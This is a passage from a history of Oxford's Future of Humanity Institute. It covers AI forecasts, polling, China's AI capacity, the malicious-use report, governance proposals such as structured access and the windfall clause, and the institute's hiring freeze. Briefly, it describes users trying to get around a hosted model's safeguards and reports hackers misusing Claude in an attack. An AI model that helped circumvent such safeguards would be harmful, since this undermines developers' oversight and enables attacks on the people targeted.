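Short-range forecasts by people who follow AI closely can do better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. Half of those forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something like extinction. Their accuracy over one year somewhat supports their view of the near future, but it gives much less support to their estimate of the danger.

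### American public opinion

One question in the agenda was when the public would become concerned about AI and start to influence policy on it. Zhang and Dafoe commissioned the polling firm YouGov to survey Americans between 6 and 14 June 2018. YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and used matching to produce a sample of 2,000 adults who resembled the population in age, sex, race, education and other respects. According to the Center for the Governance of AI, Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis plan in advance, which limits the freedom to search the data for striking results.

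Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported that after reading a short explanation of AI, 41% of Americans surveyed supported its development and 22% opposed it. Another 28% were neutral and 10% did not know, according to Packt Hub, a technology news site.

Support was stronger among people who had higher incomes or knew the technology. It reached 57% among those with a four-year college degree and 59% in households earning more than $100,000. Axios' *America is split over advancing artificial intelligence* (2019) observed that the people least supportive of AI were also the least likely to help design it and the most likely to suffer from it.

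An overwhelming majority agreed that AI and robots need careful management, in response to a question that Zhang and Dafoe adapted from a 2017 European Union survey. Respondents agreed much less about who should manage them. According to Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019), university researchers were the most trusted group, at 50% of respondents, followed by the US military at 49%. A sample of 2,000 is too small to show that the one-point difference is real.

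Opinion has since become more negative. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. Of these, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, and 37% equally concerned and excited.

Pew asked how people felt about the use of AI, while Zhang and Dafoe asked whether they supported its development. A person could be worried about AI and still want companies to develop it, so the two polls do not show that support has fallen from 41% to 9%. The trend within Pew's own polls is better evidence. The share of respondents who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, with little change after that. The share who were mainly excited fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026.

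Nearly all of the increase in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 polls, when chatbots first reached a mass audience. Concern has not fallen back as people have become more familiar with them. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), more people used chatbots than before, but views of AI and the speed of its progress were still more negative than positive, even among younger adults.

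### China's AI capabilities

Fear of a rival can start a race, so the program also needed to know how strong China really was in AI. In July 2017 China's State Council, its central government, published a plan to lead the world in AI. Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at GovAI, challenged several common beliefs about the plan using Chinese documents he had translated.

Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, identified four misconceptions:

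- That China's planning for AI began with the 2017 plan. The city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month earlier, and parts of the plan came from older science programmes.
- That the central government directs everything. Ministries, local governments, companies and universities were all pursuing interests of their own.
- That China was winning an AI arms race. Ding estimated its capabilities at about half of America's.
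- That nobody in China discussed the ethics and safety of AI. A 2017 book by researchers at the technology company Tencent and a Chinese academy called for "strong regulations".

Ding acknowledged that his evidence on safety was mixed. Of more than 150 people at the 2017 Asilomar conference on beneficial AI, only one worked at a Chinese institution. Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who had signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, only three were at Chinese institutions, all at one university in Hong Kong. People in China were discussing AI safety, but they had little contact with the discussion in the West.

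Ding built an AI Potential Index to compare the two countries. He chose four drivers of AI development, estimated each country's share of the world total for each driver, and averaged the four shares.

| Driver | What Ding measured | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor market share; funding for makers of a type of programmable chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
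| Research | AI experts; presentations at a major conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies; two measures of investment | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Index | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

China led only in data. Some people argued that data was so important that this lead would outweigh everything else, among them Qi Lu, the chief operating officer of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Ding used the index to test the idea. If data counts w times as much as each of the other drivers, the two countries are equal when

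20w + 48.5 = 5.5w + 124.6

which gives w ≈ 5.2. Ding put it more loosely, at over four. Data would have to make up almost two thirds of the index for China to draw level.

The index depends heavily on the choice of measures. For the commercial sector, Ding averaged China's 6.6% share of investment in AI companies from 2012 to 2016 with its 48% share of funding for AI start-ups in 2017, when America's share was 38%. If he had left out the 2012–2016 figures for both countries, China would have scored about 20 and the United States 32. China would still have been well behind, but it was gaining quickly.

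Ding called the index a first attempt and warned readers to pay more attention to the relative sizes than to the exact numbers. Axios soon covered it in *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* (2018). Ding's own summary had used similar language. But the index measures resources, and a country with half the resources does not necessarily have AI systems that are half as good.

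By late 2026 Chinese companies made the best open-weight models, which were some months behind the strongest public models from American companies. This gap was much smaller than the 2018 headline suggested. It does not prove the index wrong, because a developer with fewer resources can follow a leader closely by learning from its methods. But it shows that a two-to-one advantage in resources need not put the leader far ahead.

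The data measure has held up worst, because large language models learn mostly from text that people have put on the internet, and the number of phone users in a country is a poor guide to how much of that text its companies can collect. Ding had noted that data might become less important. His criticism of the arms-race story has held up better. He pointed out that China and the United States gained from each other's markets, investment and joint research, and that China might define winning differently.

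### Malicious use

FHI's race papers dealt mainly with developers who cause harm by accident. In February 2017 the institute held a workshop in Oxford on deliberate harm, with experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. A report by 26 authors followed a year later. They came from FHI, Cambridge, OpenAI, the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and other organisations, and included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

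*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) covered technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, and left out accidents, unemployment and races between developers. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and therefore more common, enable new kinds of attack, and make attacks more precise and harder to trace.

Fraudulent email is an example. A criminal can send a crude message to a million people, or spend hours writing a convincing one to a single victim. With software that can research each victim and write the message, the criminal could send a convincing message to all million. Suppose, for illustration, that a crude message fools one person in 100,000 and a personal one fools one in 20. A million crude messages would fool 10 people, and a million personal ones would fool 50,000.

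Brundage and colleagues divided the threats into three domains. In *digital security* they expected automated hacking, personalised fraud and impersonation with synthetic speech. In *physical security* they expected attacks with autonomous drones, including swarms too large for people to steer, and attacks that make self-driving vehicles crash. In *political security* they expected mass surveillance, targeted propaganda and fake videos, above all in authoritarian states but also in democracies.

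Several of the digital and political forecasts have come true. In March 2022 a fake video showed the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of colleagues. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, had used its Claude model to carry out most of an attack on about thirty organisations.

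The 2018 report's forecasts about physical attacks are harder to match to events. The new danger in those forecasts was drones that need no pilot, but people have piloted most of the cheap drones that have become central to the war in Ukraine.

The Arup fraud and the hacking campaign came after the five-year period had ended, so Brundage and colleagues predicted the kinds of attack better than their timing. They also gave no probabilities, and a forecast that AI will make existing attacks more common is hard to prove wrong. The 2016 survey's date for folding laundry was specific enough to test, and it turned out to be wrong. Brundage and colleagues also analyzed whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI in the long run, but reached no firm answer.

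"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" made four general recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. AI researchers should consider how others might misuse their work and warn the people affected. The field should borrow good practices from disciplines with more experience of misuse, such as computer security. A wider range of people should take part in the discussion.

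These are hard to object to and require little of any particular organisation. The priorities for further research were more specific and included attacks on a system by testers looking for its weaknesses, confidential reporting of flaws, a risk assessment before publishing sensitive research, and monitoring of the resources needed for AI. Brundage and colleagues also suggested exploring central access licensing, in which people could use a powerful system without receiving a copy of it. This would put into practice the partial openness that Bostrom had favoured a year earlier, but the developer would decide who could use the system and for what.

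## Policy proposals of 2018–2022 and what became of them

In their 2018 report on malicious use, Brundage and colleagues advised AI researchers to assess the risks before publishing sensitive work, but did not say how to weigh them. Toby Shevlane, a law researcher at Oxford who worked with GovAI, took up the problem with Dafoe. Over the next few years, their colleagues worked on ways to check developers' promises, set technical standards and share the profits of AI. In two studies, they also looked for lessons in the history of the atomic bomb.

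Much of what FHI proposed now exists in some form, but FHI was not necessarily responsible. Other institutions worked on many of the same ideas, and some companies acted on them before FHI wrote about them.

### Releasing research and models

Computer security researchers usually favour publishing the software flaws they find, after giving the maker time to prepare a fix. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that AI researchers had borrowed this conclusion without checking that it suited their field. Publication is more likely to help attackers more than defenders if the attackers would not have found the knowledge anyway, or if no adequate defence is possible.

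Suppose that 20 criminals would discover a software flaw on their own, and that 100 would know about it after publication. If publication also leads to a patch that protects 95% of computers, those 100 criminals can attack only 5% of computers, which is less dangerous than 20 criminals who can attack all of them.

Now suppose the publication describes a method for imitating voices. No software patch can make people better at recognizing a fake. If warnings and detection software protect only 30% of potential victims, 100 criminals can still attack the other 70%, and publication has made things worse.

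This approach is difficult to apply because researchers must estimate these quantities before they publish, when they know least about them. The developers making the judgement may also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Leading companies now publish much less about their best models than they did in 2018, but this is weak evidence that they accepted the argument. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding details of how it had built the model.

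In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) described an alternative to publishing a model or keeping it secret. The developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets people use it through an online service. For this to work, the developer has to restrict what people can do with the model and prevent them from removing the restrictions. Users who can only send requests to the model can't retrain it to remove its safeguards, as they could with their own copy. They have to find a way around the safeguards, and the developer can watch for attempts, close accounts and repair weaknesses.

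Structured access gives the developer a great deal of power, and outside researchers may be unable to examine the model closely enough to tell whether it is safe. It also does little to prevent misuse if another developer releases an equally capable model for anyone to download. Shevlane thought that both the services that provide structured access and the institutions around them needed much more development.

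The companies with the strongest models now sell access to them in this way. OpenAI began doing so with GPT-3 in June 2020, a year and a half before Shevlane's paper, which presented such services as early examples of the practice. OpenAI said at the time that a service would bring in revenue, that few customers could run so large a model themselves, and that a service would let the company respond to misuse more easily.

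FHI may have had some earlier influence. The 2018 report had suggested central access licensing, and some of its authors worked at OpenAI, so people there knew of the idea before the company adopted it. But the company's other two reasons would have been sufficient on their own. Shevlane's clearer contribution was to name the practice and explain what it required.

*Structured transparency* is the broader idea of sharing information for one purpose without making it available for other purposes. According to Sandberg, it emerged from debates on privacy and surveillance around the time of a 2016 FHI workshop on cryptography, whose participants included Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke, Ben Garfinkel, Dafoe and others set it out in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020).

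"Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency" starts from three problems with sharing information. Someone who receives information can copy it and use it again. Useful information often comes bundled with private details. And if an overseer checks how people use the information, someone has to check the overseer.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a drug causes heart attacks, and a hospital has the relevant records. Trask and his co-authors would break the task down into five requirements:

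- *Input privacy*: the researcher can run the calculation without seeing the records.
- *Output privacy*: the result does not reveal facts about any one patient.
- *Input verification*: the researcher can tell that the records are genuine.
- *Output verification*: both sides can tell that the computer ran the agreed calculation.
- *Flow governance*: neither side can change these rules alone.

The same methods could let an inspector test a company's model without copying it or showing the company the test questions. That would help with the treaty inspection problem Dafoe had raised in his research agenda. But the stronger cryptographic methods are very slow when applied to large models, and they can prove only that a test ran correctly, not that it was a good test.

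Trask had founded OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for this purpose, before the paper appeared. In 2022 OpenMined joined a project with the governments of New Zealand and the United States, Twitter and Microsoft to let outsiders study recommendation algorithms privately. Trask therefore connects the paper to the project, but OpenMined deserves most of the credit for the software.

### Promises that outsiders can check

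By 2020 many AI companies had published ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether the companies followed them. Rival developers could not easily tell either, which gave them less reason to restrain themselves.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed ten ways to make developers' claims verifiable. Miles Brundage, who had moved from FHI to OpenAI, led the work with researchers at OpenAI, Cambridge and elsewhere. FHI's Jade Leung, Carrick Flynn and Allan Dafoe were among the 59 authors.

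| Kind | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Institutional | Outside audits; attacks by teams looking for weaknesses; rewards for finding bias and safety problems; shared reports of incidents |
| Software | Records of how developers built and used a system; research on interpreting models; machine learning that protects private data |
| Hardware | Secure chips; precise measurement of computing power; computing power for academic researchers |

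Checking a single promise may require several of these methods. Suppose a company promises never to train a model above a certain size without outside tests. Measurements of its computing power would show that it had done a large training run, its records would show which model the run produced, and an auditor could confirm that somebody had tested that model. Without the measurements, the company could hide the run and show the auditor a smaller model.

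A company can still choose which promises to make. It might invite auditors to confirm that it deletes customers' data on time but make no checkable claim about whether its next model could escape human control. The most important claims are also the hardest to verify, because nobody has a reliable test for many of the dangers.

The institutional mechanisms have been adopted most widely. Developers now routinely hire people to attack their models before release, and the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group, opened a public database of AI incidents in late 2020. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out such tests and report serious incidents. The Act also uses the amount of computation in training to identify these models, but it relies on developers to report the figure rather than on chips to measure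 it.

The Act does not mention the 2020 report, but laws rarely cite research papers, so that proves little either way. Audits were standard in finance, and deliberate attacks were standard in computer security, long before anyone at FHI or OpenAI recommended them for AI. The law resembles the report, but both could have drawn on several other sources.

### Technical standards

Peter Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance*, an FHI technical report of April 2019, addressed how hard it is to get many countries to follow the same rules. If one country alone imposes strict requirements, developers may move their work elsewhere. A treaty could prevent this but might take decades.

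Cihon proposed making more use of the existing bodies that write international technical standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission had set up a joint committee on AI in 2017. Companies often adopt such standards because their customers ask for them, and World Trade Organization rules press governments to base technical regulations on them. A standard for testing AI systems could therefore spread through trade, without a new treaty. Cihon urged leading AI laboratories to send experts to the committees and to develop their own standards, which the committees could later adopt.

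Standards work best once engineers agree on good practice. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that a system much more capable than people is safe, so a standards committee could not write adequate requirements. It might instead settle on weak ones that allow companies to be certified and give the public false confidence. Large companies can also afford to send more people to the meetings than universities or charities can.

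The joint committee published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, in December 2023. It covers how an organisation should assign responsibility, assess risks and review its own work. A certificate shows that a company has these processes, but not that its models are safe.

European law comes closer to what Cihon had in mind. If a company follows the official European standards for high-risk AI systems, the AI Act presumes that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. But the EU has regulated many other products this way since the 1980s, so Cihon's report need not have inspired the arrangement. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready.

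### Impact statements at AI conferences

Researchers can also consider misuse when they submit a paper. In 2018 a group of computer scientists led by Brent Hecht proposed that reviewers expect authors to discuss the harm their work might do. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began to require a statement on broader impacts.

FHI researchers helped write a guide for authors who had to meet this requirement, though they had not invented it. They then studied it in *Institutionalizing Ethics in AI Through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), which Carina Prunkl wrote with Carolyn Ashurst, Markus Anderljung, Dafoe and others. They hoped the statements would help researchers notice harmful uses earlier and strengthen the norm of taking responsibility for them. They also listed reasons the statements might fail, including the lack of agreed good practice, the time needed to write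 them, and the difficulty of predicting how people will use basic research.

They proposed clearer guidance, more openness about how reviewers would use the statements, incentives to write them honestly and public discussion of whether to keep them. These measures would not help researchers much in predicting the effects of their work. For example, a researcher who develops a faster method for training neural networks may only be able to say truthfully that people could use it for almost anything.

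In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a question about harmful effects in a longer checklist, with more guidance. The change fits part of the advice from Prunkl and her co-authors, but the organisers could also draw on a year of their own experience. ICML, another leading conference, later required an impact statement but supplied a stock sentence for authors who saw nothing particular to report. Authors can meet the requirement by pasting in that sentence without thinking about the question, as critics of the original rule had feared.

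### The windfall clause

The windfall clause is more fully FHI's work than the proposals above, since all six of its authors worked at GovAI. Bostrom had suggested in *Superintelligence* that a company could promise to share any annual profits above a trillion dollars. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) turned a similar idea into a contract, under which a company would commit in advance to donate part of its profits if AI ever made them extremely large.

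The proposal was meant for a future in which AI can do most human work. Income would shift from wages to the owners of the machines, and a few companies might own most of them. Governments could tax those companies, but each would spend the revenue mainly on its own citizens, while people in every country could lose their jobs.

The size of the donation depends on a company's annual pre-tax profit as a share of world output. O'Keefe and his co-authors worked through an example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expected world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

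| Profit as a share of world output | Rate of donation | Profit in this band | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268bn | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412bn | $24.12bn |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320bn | $464bn |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000bn | $488.12bn |

The company would give away just under 10% of its profit. Each rate applies only to the profit within its band, as in an income tax, so the company always keeps more by earning more. Because the bands are tied to world output, ordinary economic growth doesn't turn the clause into a tax on normal profits.

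When the report came out, only the oil company Saudi Aramco had profits above 0.1% of world output. Apple's were about 0.06% in 2018. In its 2025 financial year Apple earned about $133 billion before tax, slightly more than 0.1% of a world economy of roughly $117 trillion, so it would have owed about $160 million. No company has come close to the 20% band.

Companies might agree to the clause because it costs little as long as large profits are unlikely. In the conference version of *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) imagined a company with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060. Using a 10% annual discount rate, they estimated the present value of the expected cost at about $650 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash that year. Their assumptions seem to give a figure nearer $1 billion, but a large technology company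 could afford even that.

The low expected cost also matters legally. American managers must act in their company's interests, and courts judge their decisions by what they could have known at the time. O'Keefe and his co-authors compared the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion, but that did not make them unreasonable for a company then worth far less.

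However, the promise becomes more expensive as success becomes more likely. A company with a 30% chance of the same profits would face 30 times the expected cost of a company with a 1% chance. With each year that they do well, the companies whose signatures matter most therefore have less reason to sign.

A company that has signed may also try to avoid paying, and O'Keefe and his co-authors addressed several ways it could do so. The contract could cover the whole corporate group, so that moving profits to a subsidiary would not help. If a company sold its AI to someone who had not signed, the sale price would count as profit. They conceded that other loopholes probably remained.

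*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, by a law student, makes a more serious objection, based on English law. If a company broke the contract, a court would normally award compensation, and a judge who considered enormous AI profits a remote possibility might award very little. If the company had a 30% chance of having to pay in full, breaking the contract would cost it, on average, 30% of what it owed plus legal fees. A company that cared only about money would therefore break it.

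This objection is strongest if the company acts early, for instance by selling its technology before it has earned much. Once huge profits appear in its accounts, the sum it owes is easier to prove. The student suggested that companies promise shares instead of money, because English courts are more willing to order someone to hand over unique shares than to make a promised payment.

Critics also disagreed about what the clause would do to competition between developers. Sharing the winner's profits should make losing less painful, and teams in FHI's race model take fewer risks when they mind less about a rival winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* found that a clause could make competing companies more careful if they believed the winner would pay.

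*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues, by contrast, that the clause could give chief executives more reason to want to win the race and to fear losing it to a rival with different politics. A chief executive who owns 10% of a company normally controls 10% of its profit. Under a clause that took half the profit, the executive would own only 5% of it, but might direct the half taken by the clause to favoured causes.

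The disagreement depends on who controls the money. The 2020 report sketched trusts that the company would not run, as a reader pointed out in reply to the critic. The critic answered that no company seemed to have set up a binding trust, and that managers would probably have great influence over the design of one. Naming the beneficiaries in advance would remove much of the problem, but companies that agreed on them together might face problems under competition law. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examined that risk for this and other kinds of cooperation between developers.

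O'Keefe and his co-authors accepted that taxing the profits might be better overall, but a clause needs only a company's consent, and the money can be spent abroad. They also considered reducing the donation if the combined burden of the clause and taxes became too heavy. Without such a provision, a company in the top band could owe more than a dollar on each extra dollar it earned if the tax rate were above 50%.

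No AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. Two have made arrangements that resemble it in part.

| | Windfall clause | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic Public Benefit Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it receives | Part of annual profits | Shares | Shares |
| When it receives more | Profits rise relative to world output | The company reaches a valuation milestone | The company's value rises by 50% and the board agrees |
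| Who controls it | An outside trust, in the report's sketches | The nonprofit that controls OpenAI | Anthropic |

In 2019, before the FHI report, OpenAI limited its earliest investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with any excess going to its nonprofit. O'Keefe and his co-authors cited this limit as a precedent, and OpenAI was one of their funders, so the company influenced the proposal. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*, OpenAI removed the limit when it reorganised in October 2025. The nonprofit instead received shares worth about $130 billion, as Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone*, and will receive more if OpenAI becomes valuable enough.

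Anthropic announced its fund a year later. Under Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund starts with 5% of the company's shares, and the board may add 2% for each 50% rise in value above a baseline. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, put the initial stake at about $74 billion in late November and cited a report that the baseline was $83 a share. If that baseline is correct, the next increase could come at $124.50 a share, when 7% of the company would be worth roughly $150 billion.

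This resembles a version of the clause that O'Keefe and his co-authors also considered, in which a company issues shares to a nonprofit once its profits or market value pass a threshold. One advantage over the main proposal is that the shares have value long before profits reach 1% of world output. But Anthropic owns the fund, the additions are optional, and the company has not said when it will distribute anything. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that such a fund, unlike an American foundation, need not pay out 5% a year. Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their shares, though Canelakes notes that they can revoke the pledge.

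The published terms of these arrangements resemble FHI's proposal but don't show that it influenced them. Sandberg calls the windfall clause influential, and the best evidence for this is in later proposals. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents it as a middle way between voluntary giving and taxation. The Future of Life Institute describes the Windfall Trust, a project to design a fund in which everyone on earth would have a share, as an answer to how the clause's money should be distributed.

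OpenAI has since moved towards a national version. In April 2026 it proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI-driven growth and pay the returns directly to citizens. It has reportedly discussed giving the US government 1% to 5% of its own shares to start one, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Such a fund could be harder for a company to abandon than a private pledge. But the clause would also benefit people in other countries, which O'Keefe and his co-authors considered a primary advantage over most taxes, and a national fund would give that up.

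### The Baruch Plan and the atomic bomb

The proposals above rely mostly on companies, but companies cannot stop two governments from racing each other. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), by the historian Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe, examines an early attempt to prevent such a race. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to reactors. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto.

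The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system of controls was working. The Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first and discuss controls afterwards. The American proposal meant that inspectors would examine Soviet industry while the United States still had its monopoly, whereas the Soviet one meant that the United States would disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan in December 1946, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Soviet opposition prevented it from taking effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

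Zaidi and Dafoe concluded that even radical plans for international control can win wide support when a technology threatens everyone's survival, but that this support can be fragile and some of it insincere. Secrecy made sound policy harder. Public opinion could favour cooperation, but it was poorly informed and open to manipulation. Scientists had influence when they understood politics as well as physics. Governments mostly improvised, and few people followed a clear long-term strategy.

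Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) summarizes how the weapon came to exist and draws lessons for other technologies of similar importance. GovAI published the report after it had left Oxford, while Ord was still at FHI.

Several episodes in that history closely fit FHI's theoretical work. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep quiet about research that might lead to a bomb, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results anyway. One group's decision to publish was enough to defeat the effort, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. Many scientists later joined the American project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near one, but the project continued even though there was no longer a race. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist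 known to have left because Germany was not close to a bomb.

The comparison with AI has limits. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make, while anyone with enough storage can copy a trained model. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent, but they have many harmless uses. Governments controlled nuclear research from early in the war, whereas private companies lead in AI and earn money from it. After Hiroshima, everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do, but experts still disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a comparable disaster. The Baruch Plan's failure can show what obstacles a similar plan might meet, but not which changes would have saved the original.

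No international body now has the power to license or inspect AI development. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, but neither can impose rules. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, though they did not cite Zaidi and Dafoe. That agency, which dates from 1957, inspects nuclear plants that countries own, whereas the authority Baruch proposed would have owned or managed the dangerous ones itself.

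## The freeze on hiring and fundraising, 2020–2022

FHI researchers wrote several of these proposals while the institute was losing its ability to recruit. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. The limits, with some negotiated exceptions, were still in force in mid-2022, when FHI had no more staff than in 2017.

The faculty has not explained its reasons in detail. Chris Timpson, who became its chair in 2018, declined to comment to Ough. The university answered Ough's detailed questions with its earlier general statement about FHI's closure, which does not mention the freeze. Most of the evidence therefore comes from people who worked at FHI or funded it, and the faculty may have had reasons they did not know about or chose not to repeat.

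### Why a faculty can stop a group that has money

As part of the university, FHI could not accept a donor's money itself. Oxford signed the grant agreements, employed the researchers and answered to funders and regulators for their work. The faculty handled most of this for the university, so FHI could not offer anyone a job itself, even when it had a large grant to pay the salary.

These powers come with obligations. Under British employment law, letting a fixed-term contract run out counts as a dismissal, and an employee with two years' service can claim redundancy pay. An employer is also responsible for its staff's safety when they travel and for the personal data they handle. Faculty staff had to do the paperwork for all this, and a donation for researchers does not automatically fund more administrators. According to Ough, FHI had grown larger than the faculty itself.

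One FHI administrator calculated the effort needed to get a small grant into the institute's account within the faculty. Sandberg reports that it took reading and writing 308 emails, even though the funder and the university had already approved the grant. The administrator jokingly proposed "the Oxford" as a unit for that amount of effort. At five minutes per email, it would be almost 26 hours of work.

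Sandberg does not date this episode or say who caused the delay. It is also a single case, which staff probably remembered because it was extreme. But it shows that the faculty's administration could delay money that nobody objected to.

In another case FHI lost the money altogether. During the first wave of COVID-19, the FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project that advised officials from several governments and, by Sandberg's account, reached 10,000 users a day. Kulveit wanted to expand it to produce medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which could have warned of a second wave, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for software engineers from outside Oxford, and the expansion never happened.

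Kulveit told Ough that universities process grants too slowly for a crisis, and that he came to worry about the same problem with other risks FHI studied. The expansion would have had to start by about the summer of 2020 to be useful before a second wave. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020, so the university's ordinary rules, rather than the freeze, probably blocked the grant. FHI already had trouble using money quickly before the fundraising freeze.

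### From worsening relations to a freeze

Several former staff told Ough that relations with the faculty worsened after Timpson became chair in 2018. That year, FHI also received the largest donation in the faculty's history and began to expand quickly. The new chair may have been stricter, but any chair would have had many more contracts, visitors and expense claims to deal with, so it is hard to separate the two effects.

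Many of the disputes were small. The faculty criticised FHI staff for using Gmail instead of the university's email system and for travelling without risk assessments. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes a SIM card that FHI bought for a visitor and forgot to cancel, so the faculty had to keep paying the monthly charges.

In 2019 FHI's staff listed threats to the institute's survival in a shared document and voted on one another's suggestions. One participant told Ough that many people had named some form of administrative obstruction, and some had specifically mentioned a hiring freeze. Another suggestion, which received ten votes, was that too much of FHI's research would stay in private documents and have little influence, which the participant thought had happened to the list itself.

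Bostrom later said he wished he had "pulled the plug" on FHI in 2019 or 2020. He believed the faculty had been adding rules and procedures at that time to slow the institute down. All the former staff Ough interviewed for his article believed the later freezes had the same purpose. They were well placed to describe the effects of the rules but could only infer the faculty's motives.

Ough reports that the hiring freeze still came as a shock. FHI could not take on new staff or research scholars, and a separate freeze stopped it from raising funds. Sandberg and the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement give only the year, 2020, for the start of both freezes. People who already had contracts kept their jobs, and the faculty announced only in late 2023 that it would let the remaining contracts lapse. At least one new researcher started as late as October 2021, apparently on an offer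 made before the freeze.

The faculty may have intended the freeze to be temporary, as a way of forcing FHI to reform rather than a first step towards closing it. According to *Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI*, an online post that blamed Bostrom for the breakdown, FHI could not hire again until it had resolved its administrative problems. But the post was written to argue for Bostrom's removal, and the faculty has not said publicly what FHI would have had to change.

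The pandemic may have affected the timing of recruitment in 2020, but it cannot explain why the limits applied to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in particular or why they lasted into 2022. Many universities cut back on recruitment in 2020, and *Research Scholars Programme*, an FHI page for applicants, said that applications should open in 2021 but that the timing was uncertain, partly because of COVID. However, the Global Priorities Institute, another research group in the same faculty, went on hiring after FHI had to stop.

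### The unspent grant

Sandberg writes that much of the 2018 award of £13.3 million remained unspent because the faculty had limited capacity to process hires and then imposed freezes. The award was especially vulnerable to both problems because everything beyond the first £6 million depended on recruiting staff.

No published account gives the unspent amount, but the funder's records allow a minimum estimate. At $1.30 to the pound, Open Philanthropy committed about £9.4 million of the £13.43 million maximum, so about £4 million, or 30%, seems never to have reached FHI. The unspent total would be higher if FHI also did not spend some of the committed money.

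Four million pounds would have supported 22 researchers for three years, if each cost £60,000 a year including pension and other employment costs. That is more than half as many people as FHI employed at its peak.

After the closure, a higher estimate circulated online that FHI had at least £10 million in the bank in 2020. This was inferred from Sandberg's remark about the unspent grant, not taken from any accounts, and is probably too high. If FHI had received everything Open Philanthropy committed from the 2018 award, still held the £1.3 million in reserves it had planned in 2017, and received about £2 million from two further grants in 2020, the total would have been £12.7 million. To have £10 million left at the end of 2020, it could have spent only £2.7 million of this in two and a half years. That is about £1.1 million a year, roughly what FHI was spending in 2017, before it grew to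 40 people.

FHI had some other income, such as its European grant, so this calculation does not rule out the estimate. But Open Philanthropy was still holding the part of the award that depended on hiring, and had never paid it to FHI.

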